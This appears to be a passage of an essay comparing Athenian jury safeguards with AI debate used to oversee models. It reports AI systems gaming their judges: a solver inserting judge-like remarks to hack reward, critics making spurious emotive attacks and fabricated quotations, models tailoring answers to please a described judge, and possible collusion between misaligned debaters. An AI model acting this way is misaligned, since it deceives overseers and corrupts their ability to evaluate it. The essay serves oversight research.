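Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people reach the truth, and Liu and colleagues found that rhetoric could sway them towards either side. These results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. The experiment on scientific claims compared judges before and after a debate between two copies of the same model, which presumably argued with similar skill. The detective experiment compared debates in which one side had a rhetorical advantage with debates in which neither did. It had no judges who decided without a debate, so we can't tell from it whether debate was worse than the alternatives. A lone consultant could also have used jargon, and there would have been no opponent to object to it.

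Suppose the honest side wins 58 of 100 debates when neither side uses a rhetorical device, and a side that uses one wins nine more. These numbers come from two different tasks, so they are only an illustration.

| Who uses the device | Honest side wins, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 58 |
| Only the honest side | 67 |
| Only the dishonest side | 49 |
| Both sides | about 58 |

If only one side uses the device, and that side is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, average accuracy stays at 58 percent. A researcher who measured only that average would see no problem. But each debater would win about nine more debates in a hundred by using the device, whichever answer it defended. Debate would still help, but the benefit would depend on neither side being much better at rhetoric than the other.

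In the same way, Demosthenes' speech for Phormio may have both informed the jurors and won extra votes by its skill.

A device could also do more damage than this simple sum implies. If it makes a judge stop checking the evidence, the honest debater may lose the advantage of being right, and would not regain it by using the same device. Neither experiment tested this.

### Who the judges were and what they read

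The participants were mostly strangers doing a short job for money. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. In the experiment on scientific claims, average pay ranged from about £10 to £20 an hour, depending on the condition. A wrong verdict did not cause anyone to lose property or go into exile, as it could in an Athenian court.

The low stakes could bias the results in either direction. People might read more carefully if a life depended on their verdict, which would make technique less effective. They might also be angrier or more frightened, and Aristotle thought such feelings spoiled a juror's judgment. In the one direct test of an incentive, Recchia and colleagues offered some participants a £6 bonus for good questioning. It made no detectable difference to their accuracy, but £6 is a small sum.

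The debates were also short. A complete debate on a scientific claim was no more than 600 words, which takes a few minutes to read, whereas Athenian jurors could spend a whole day on one public suit. A longer debate gives an honest debater more room to expose a mistake and a dishonest one more room to overwhelm the judge with detail. These experiments cannot show which effect would be larger.

Most of the judges had no practice. Participants in the scientific and detective experiments read one real debate each, far fewer than a regular Athenian juror heard. Practice might teach judges to recognize common tricks, especially if they learned afterwards which side was right, but none of these experiments tested whether it helps.

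Debaters could also be more dangerous than the ones in these experiments, which were general-purpose models told to argue for an assigned answer and not trained to persuade these judges. In the experiment on scientific claims, the debaters had no information about the judge's beliefs. Lysias, by contrast, had years to learn what persuaded Athenian juries.

The researchers wrote the scientific statements without expert review, so a few of the answers they counted as correct could be wrong or open to dispute. Such errors would add noise to the results without obviously favouring debate.

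### Questions with no right answer

Carro and colleagues left moral and political questions out of their experiment on scientific claims because nobody can score the answers. A judge may change his mind after a debate about whether to break a promise, but the change does not show that his judgment has improved.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had already studied such questions, using only AI models as debaters and judge. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and contentious opinion questions, and kept the 145 on which four models gave stable answers even when the wording changed. They treated a model's usual answer as its belief. This convenient definition doesn't require a view on whether a model believes things as a person does.

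All four models won more often when they argued for the answer they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This is encouraging for AI debate because sincerity might be the closest testable thing to honesty on a moral question.

The debaters lost more often when they argued against their own beliefs, even though they apparently argued better. Another AI model compared individual arguments without being told which ones matched the debater's beliefs, and it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant.

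The judge's opinions could explain both results. The judge chose the same answer in 78% to 86% of repeated trials of a question, whichever models were debating. If it shared the debaters' opinions, perhaps because AI developers train their models on similar material, the sincere side was often the side it already favoured. A weak argument for the answer it favoured could then beat a strong argument for the other. The experiment can't rule this out, and human judges with different opinions might not have favoured the sincere side.

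The models also often changed their answers to suit the judge. Before some debates, the researchers let a model choose which answer to defend and described the judge as someone likely to disagree with it. For example, a model that had favored duty over revenge might be told that the judge was vindictive and believed in taking the law into his own hands. The models rarely changed their answers when they had no description of the judge.

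This resembles Socrates' complaint in the *Gorgias* about orators who give listeners what they enjoy. It is also a problem for judges who hope to learn from which side the debaters choose, since two debaters may agree with the judge only because they know what he thinks.

Even if human judges could reliably tell when a debater was sincere, that would not show whether the debater was right. Aeschines and Demosthenes may both have believed what they told the jury about the crown. A model with a sincere but mistaken view of a moral question would have the same advantage as one whose view was right.

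## Which Athenian safeguards would protect a panel judging AI debaters

The Athenians designed their courts to make it hard to bribe, intimidate or hand-pick a jury. The main danger in AI debate is judge hacking, in which a debater learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, but some Athenian precautions still help against it.

| Athenian safeguard | Threat at Athens | Does AI debate have this threat? |
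|---|---|---|
| Draw on the day | Bribes, and speeches fitted to known jurors | Only the second |
| Large panels | Bribes, and one man's bad judgment | Yes, but size only cures mistakes that differ |
| Secret ballot | Revenge, and checks on bribed jurors | Hardly, unless the panel's employer wants a particular answer |
| Equal time | One side talking for longer | Yes |
| No discussion | Jurors swaying one another | Yes, above all among copies of one model |
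| Fine for a weak prosecution | Baseless charges | Yes |

### How a debater learns to hack its judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes training a model to solve competition mathematics problems. The solver earned its reward by convincing a weaker model, acting as judge, that its answer was right. (RLAIF means reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task.) The researchers kept the correct answers out of the training and used them to tell when the solver was fooling the judge.

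When the solver had no opponent, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to insert remarks that looked like the judge's own. Less than a third of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its answers. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Adding a critic to argue against each answer kept the judge reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. The two-point gain from the critic is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

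*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (Wells et al., 2026) reports a more worrying result from a similar experiment. The solver became more accurate too, but the critic learned to attack every answer in harsh, emotive language. In the longer debates, the critic first agreed that the answer looked correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers. The published results come from a single run of each method, so they are better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

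The solver improved even though the judge got worse, which is possible if the judge still accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. For example, a judge that accepts 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones is very poor, but the solver still earns more by being correct. This would not have helped an Athenian defendant, who needed a fair verdict in his own case.

Zhou (2026) examined models that train on their own verdicts in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, and argues that a model's opinion of an answer it has just seen does not reliably indicate whether the answer is correct. All three studies used AI judges. How quickly a debater would learn to exploit a human panel is still unknown.

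An AI debater would get more practice than Lysias did with his 233 or so genuine speeches. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates at every training step, so their debaters received 51,200 verdicts over 100 steps, for about $250 of computing.

In both debate experiments, one model played both parts, much as Demosthenes probably wrote for both sides of the quarrel over Pasion's bank. This equalizes skill but not the strength of the two cases, because a false answer can be easier to believe than the true one. It also doesn't equalize the roles. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the critic can fit its attack to an answer it has already read, while the solver has to write an answer that will survive an attack it hasn't seen.

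### Drawing the judges at the last minute

Besides making bribery harder, the daily draw stopped litigants from preparing a speech for particular jurors, and that benefit carries over to AI debate.

Suppose a pool contains ten judges, each with a different weakness that would give a debater 30 extra wins in a hundred. A debater that always faces the same judge can learn to exploit that judge's weakness and gain all 30. If a lottery picks the judge after the debater has finished its argument, exploiting one weakness gains only three extra wins on average. The lottery stops helping if the debater can exploit all ten weaknesses in one speech, or if all ten judges have the same weakness.

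Athenian speechwriters could not predict which jurors the lottery would pick, so they wrote for the kind of man who usually turned up. A debater trained against the whole pool of judges will likewise learn to persuade the typical judge. Developers could therefore keep some judges out of training and use them only to check the debater. If it wins far more often before its training judges than before the reserved ones, it has probably learned the training judges' weaknesses. The Athenians could not have run this check, because speechwriters learned something about jurors from every case a juror heard.

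### Why 501 judges can be worse than one

If *n* judges vote independently, *n* is odd and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

The second column below sets *p* at 55%. The third assumes that the dishonest side's rhetoric lowers it by 8.6 points, to 46.4%.

| Number of judges | Majority right, *p* = 55% | Majority right, *p* = 46.4% |
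|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 46% |
| 51 | 76% | 30% |
| 201 | 92% | 15% |
| 501 | 99% | 5% |
| 1,501 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

A panel of 501 needs 251 correct votes for a correct majority. If each judge is right 55% of the time, the panel averages 276 correct votes and the count is rarely more than 22 away from that, so the majority is nearly always right. At 46.4%, the average is 232 and the count varies about as little, so the majority is nearly always wrong.

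The 8.6-point shift comes from Liu and colleagues' study using detective stories, in which each person judged alone. They did not test panels, so the figures in the last column are calculations rather than findings. These figures also depend heavily on the judges' starting accuracy. If each judge began at 60%, the same rhetoric would reduce that to 51.4%, and a panel of 501 would still be right about 73% of the time.

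Variety among judges helps if it means that fewer of them fall for the same trick. If the rhetoric works on only a third of the pool, the judges' average accuracy drops from 55% to about 52%, and a randomly drawn panel of 501 is right about 83% of the time. But if that third is three times as easily swayed, average accuracy is back at 46.4% and variety barely helps.

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) recommends juries as a remedy for judge hacking. Carro and colleagues describe this argument as theoretical. A varied jury may make judge hacking harder, but adding jurors will not help if they all share a bias.

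The evidence from AI judges so far supports the warning about shared bias better than it supports the remedy. Kenton and colleagues had their judge vote eight times on every answer and averaged the votes, yet the solver without a critic still learned to exploit the judge. Averaging votes from one model reduces random variation but doesn't remove the biases those votes share.

Using different models may not be enough either. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, the best models mostly got the same cases wrong, so the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model. Three judges that were each right 89% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would have reached about 97%.

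In Carro and colleagues' experiment on scientific claims, increasing a panel from three to seven copies of one AI model raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 53.8% to 56.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had told some copies to hold a false belief, and when these formed the majority, the panel usually adopted their mistake. They did not test panels of different models, which the argument for juries depends on most.

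The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposes another defence in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Suppose people answer 99 out of 100 ordinary questions correctly. Debaters who choose which smaller questions to ask them could steer every argument towards the one they get wrong. UK AISI would let the critic overrule the human answer on up to 1% of questions, so the other side could win only with an argument that holds up despite that many mistakes.

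Deciding which questions the 1% refers to is difficult. Trained debaters may ask questions that people rarely consider, and people could be wrong about most of those while still being right 99% of the time in ordinary life.

### Secret votes and silent jurors

AI debaters are unlikely to take revenge on a judge or check whether a bribed judge voted as agreed. A human judge might still want a secret ballot if the company that built the debaters also pays the panel and prefers a particular answer, but then the company could not identify judges who vote carelessly.

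Secrecy cannot keep the result from debaters in training, because they learn from it. Kenton and colleagues rewarded the solver with its share of the eight votes. A count out of eight has nine possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits, while a plain win or loss carries at most one. Developers could reveal only the winner, which would slow the debater in learning the judge's weaknesses but probably also in learning mathematics.

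Hiding who the judges are and what they think is more useful. In the earlier experiment on moral questions, models often changed their answer once they had a description of the judge.

The Athenian rule against conferring suits a panel of identical AI judges. Carro and colleagues had three copies of one model discuss debates as a panel. When the panel did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their vote 25% of the time and those in the majority 8%. When it had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges with the right answer changed their vote somewhat more often than those with the wrong one.

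In panels that mixed different models, judges in the minority were more likely to switch when they were wrong, so the Athenian rule against discussion may be a mistake for a mixed panel. However, *SLMJury* found that discussion never beat the best judge in the group acting alone, though it tested only one method of discussion, on questions of whether an answer was correct.

Unlike the bronze discs Athenian jurors voted with, a modern ballot could also record how sure each judge is. In one experiment, 61% of people who read debates about scientific claims chose the right answer. The figure was 75% among those who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but they were only about a quarter of the participants. Developers could give confident votes more weight, but debaters would then gain by making judges feel more certain, which the consultants in the same experiment had done.

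### Speaking time and the last word

The water-clock, which limited speaking time, has the most direct support from AI experiments of all the Athenian safeguards. When Kenton and colleagues first set no length limit, the critic's attacks grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting each attack to 150 words or fewer prevented this. At 150 words the critic still became aggressive and used a lot of bold type, but the solver's accuracy held up.

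The 150-word limit did not apply to the solver's first answer, so the solver and critic did not have equal time in the Athenian sense. The limit also has the disadvantage Plato complained of, because a critic may need more words to explain a subtle mistake.

The Athenians partly solved this by stopping the clock in ordinary private suits while the clerk read out documents. Developers could similarly leave a quotation out of the word count if a program can find it in the source. The program could also catch made-up quotations, which the critic routinely produced when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words.

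The order of speeches also matters. An Athenian accuser normally spoke first and the accused replied, but in all of Wells and colleagues' debates the critic spoke last. They think this partly explains the critic's spurious attacks, and suggest that both sides could submit their final statements at the same time.

Kenton and colleagues tried letting the solver reply, much like the second speeches in an Athenian private suit. The replies made no difference with the ordinary judge, which was already performing adequately, but with the weakened judge they raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the ordinary one. The replies were full of capital letters and accusations, and their tone was presumably of little use to the judge.

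A fixed debate length also stops a judge from deciding too soon. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* could end a debate whenever they wanted, and stopping too early was a main reason for their mistakes. Athenian jurors had to wait for the vote, although they could shout a speaker down, as they did to Apollodorus.

Equal speaking time does not help much when one debater is stronger than the other. *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, in Legal Futures, reports a test of 20 AI systems as judges of legal cases. The stronger of two AI advocates won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the most extreme contests. This is a good reason to have the same model argue both sides.

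### Fines for weak attacks

In AI debate, a critic that attacks every answer is the counterpart of a prosecutor who brings baseless charges. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic was rewarded with the share of votes that the solver did not get. It therefore gained nothing by admitting that an answer was correct, but might win a vote or two by quibbling. The critic often conceded early in training but hardly ever did so by the end, even when instructed to confirm correct answers.

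A version of the one-fifth rule would change this. With eight votes, it would penalize a critic that won none or only one. If a critic's attack on a correct answer had a 10% chance of winning each vote, the critic would be penalized 81% of the time. If its attack on a wrong answer had a 50% chance, it would be penalized less than 4% of the time.

The critic would also need to be able to decline without penalty, as an Athenian could choose not to prosecute. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in some early experiments, and the results were no better than with no critic. That is discouraging, though a draw is not quite the same as choosing not to accuse.

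Like the Athenian fine, such a penalty would spare persuasive liars, and it could even silence honest critics. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic on the correct answers and rewarded it for persuading the judge of the truth. It improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent. If a penalty were added, such a critic might learn not to point out real mistakes that are hard to explain.

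Wells and colleagues suggest a large penalty for an attack that the solver can show is spurious. This penalty is closer to the Athenian suit for false testimony. It works if somebody can check the attack. Otherwise, the judge has to decide whether the attack was fair, even though the judge may have been misled by it.

Athens also fined prosecutors who dropped a public suit, to discourage deals with the defendant. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a similar risk in AI debate. Two AIs that are already somewhat misaligned could collude to fool the judge, which would make the debate worthless as a check. Drawing judges by lot would not prevent this. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope to avoid it by starting debate training before the models are misaligned enough to collude.

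### Kleros, a jury lottery online

One online service already picks jurors by lot. Kleros, launched in 2018, takes its name from the Greek word for a lot, and its digital token, the Pinakion, has the same name as the Athenian juror's ticket. Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026), in *Decentralised Justice*, describe how it works:

1. Two parties, such as a freelancer and a client, agree in advance to let Kleros settle any dispute. A smart contract, which is a program on a public digital ledger, will carry out the decision.
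2. People who want to be jurors put down Pinakion tokens as a deposit.
3. If a dispute arises, software draws a jury from these people. A larger deposit gives a better chance of selection.
4. The jurors read the evidence and vote, and their votes stay hidden until the voting is over.
5. Jurors who voted with the majority earn a reward, and the others pay a penalty.
6. The loser can appeal to a larger jury, with more money at stake.

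Kleros draws jurors by digital lottery and usually settles small disputes in days or weeks, so such a lottery is practical. But its jurors can buy extra chances to serve. The Athenians considered it an abuse when men gained extra chances by enrolling under several section letters. Kyriakides and colleagues report that people who can afford large deposits frequently dominate Kleros's jury pools.

The payments are a bigger departure from Athens, where a juror got three obols however he voted. Kleros pays jurors for voting with the majority, on the theory that they will converge on the outcome that seems fair to most people. In an AI debate, this could reward jurors for voting for the wrong answer. Suppose a juror who isn't misled by the rhetoric joins the panel of 501 whose members are right 46.4% of the time. If he votes for the right answer, he will be in the minority about 94% of the time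 and lose money, so he would do better to vote for an answer he knows is wrong.

Kyriakides and colleagues think paying jurors for agreement works better for disputes about facts or rules than for disputes about values. On a question of value, a juror could earn the reward by guessing what others think, without forming a view of his own.

### Misleading a panel when there is no right answer

The calculation for 501 judges does not apply to a pure question of value, because no judge has a probability of being right. A random panel of 501 can still measure opinion, and its result will usually be within about four percentage points of what the whole pool would have said after hearing the same debate. But if a debater's technique would have swayed the whole pool, the panel will report the altered opinion just as precisely.

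Kenton and colleagues warn that, on such questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones. To say that a debater misled the panel, we therefore need a test that does not depend on the right answer.

False statements of fact are the easiest misleading claims to check. Euthycles falsely told an Athenian jury that a decree would let people torture anyone who killed the general Charidemus. He misled any juror who voted against the decree for that reason, whatever that juror thought Charidemus deserved. Developers can check claims like this even in a debate about values. Vague claims are harder to check, and UK AISI mentions earlier OpenAI studies in which dishonest human debaters could win by using ambiguous language. Debaters could use words like "fair" and "harm" in this way.

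Another test, which an Athenian court could not run, is to hold the debate twice. Developers could draw two panels of 501 by lot from the same pool and give both the same facts and reasons, but move the rhetorical device from one side to the other. The lottery and the large panels make the two groups comparable, so by chance alone their votes would rarely differ by more than about six points. In the detective experiment, moving the device changed the vote by about 17 points. A gap that large would show that presentation was changing votes, even if nobody knew which answer was right.

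This test can fail if both panels agree because they share a prejudice. It also assumes that someone can separate the reasons from the rhetoric, which is often difficult on moral questions. Ariston's account of his beating, for example, appealed to anger, but it was also evidence of what Conon had done to him.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. This seems reasonable for hard technical questions, but on a question such as whether a promise still binds, it would only measure how far the panel agrees with the more powerful model, whose moral opinions may be no better than the panel's.

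UK AISI's proposal has a related problem. One reader asked how anyone could find the error rate it relies on when many of the questions have no known answer. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. That might work for a dispute about the effects of a policy, but people who disagree about what matters may still disagree no matter how much time they have.

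Developers could also tell the judges afterwards which persuasive devices each side had used and ask whether they stood by their votes. If many changed their minds, it would be fair to say the debater had misled them by their own standards. But whoever writes the explanation could use it to push the judges towards a different answer. If Lanni is right that Athenian juries helped to set the city's standards, then on some questions their verdicts helped determine which answer was right. A loser in such a case could complain that his opponent had tricked the jury, but he could not prove it by pointing to the correct verdict.
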